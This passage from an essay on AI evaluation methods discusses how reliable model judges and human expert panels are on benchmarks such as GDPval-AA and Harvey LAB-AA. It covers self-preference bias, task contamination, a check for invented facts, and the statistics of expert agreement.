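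Model judges can put exam answers and chat responses in roughly the right order, as shown earlier, so the objection to AI judges is too strong if it means that their rankings contain no information. But those tests don't show how well judges assess a 30-page report or a financial model, and the 66 percent agreement of OpenAI's grader is weak evidence that they do this well. The June panel reduced the influence of any one judge, which answers part of the April criticism.

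Artificial Analysis has checked for self-preference in a panel of three judges on another of its tests, Harvey LAB-AA, where models do legal work. It found minimal bias towards models from the judges' own families, and it still averages all three judges' marks. This is useful evidence for one kind of professional task, but the judges were different and marked work against a list of criteria, so it can't show that the GDPval-AA panel is neutral or that its verdicts match those of experts.

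A separate problem is that a developer can train a model on the 220 published tasks, or on close imitations, and neither human nor model judges would detect it, however accurate they were. Keeping some tasks private would address this.

Criticism of the human rating matters less since version 2.1 changed the anchor, because the ratings no longer depend on the human rating. The scale still doesn't show whether a model's work is as good as a professional's, which the human rating was meant to establish. Experts could answer that question by comparing a random sample of the leading models' work with human work, and PPI could then combine their verdicts with the panel's. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis' main index, but version 5.0 dropped it, and it continues as a separate ranking.

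### Human preference as a standard

Correcting a model judge with human labels makes its ratings agree with people, which improves them only to the extent that the people are right. The experts on GDPval agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, which gives a rough idea of how reliable one expert's verdict is. If one of two pieces of work is truly better, and each expert independently recognises it with the same probability, that probability is about 82 percent. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's automated grader would be right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of three experts about 92 percent.

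The calculation ignores ties and assumes that experts make unrelated mistakes. If they all prefer polished documents, they will agree more often without being right more often. Part of Claude Opus 4.1's lead in the first GDPval study came from its formatting, as systems-analysis.ru notes. Formatting may be a legitimate advantage in a client presentation, but it is a poor reason to prefer a set of accounts. Experts may also disagree because they want different things. Then no single verdict is correct, and a larger panel only estimates which preference is more common.

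Experts can base their preferences on facts that a casual reader would miss. In studies by the legal AI company Harvey, experts said invented facts were one of the main reasons they preferred one otherwise thorough answer over another. Artificial Analysis now checks the documents in Harvey LAB-AA for such errors directly. A model lists statements that seem to contradict the case files or have no basis in them, and a second review of the same files confirms or rejects each one. One serious error reduces the task's score to zero. The check still relies on a model judge, but a reader can verify each error against the case files.

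Expert panels are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, calls human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks but warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. If a new panel rated the newer models, part of the gap between old and new models' ratings could be due to the change of judges.

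Volunteers and paid crowdworkers are easier to find, but the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved applies to them too. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, and the majority vote of crowdworkers is right about 90 percent of its answers. The crowd makes twice as many mistakes as the model, so even an unlimited number of its votes can at most double the value of the doctors' labels.
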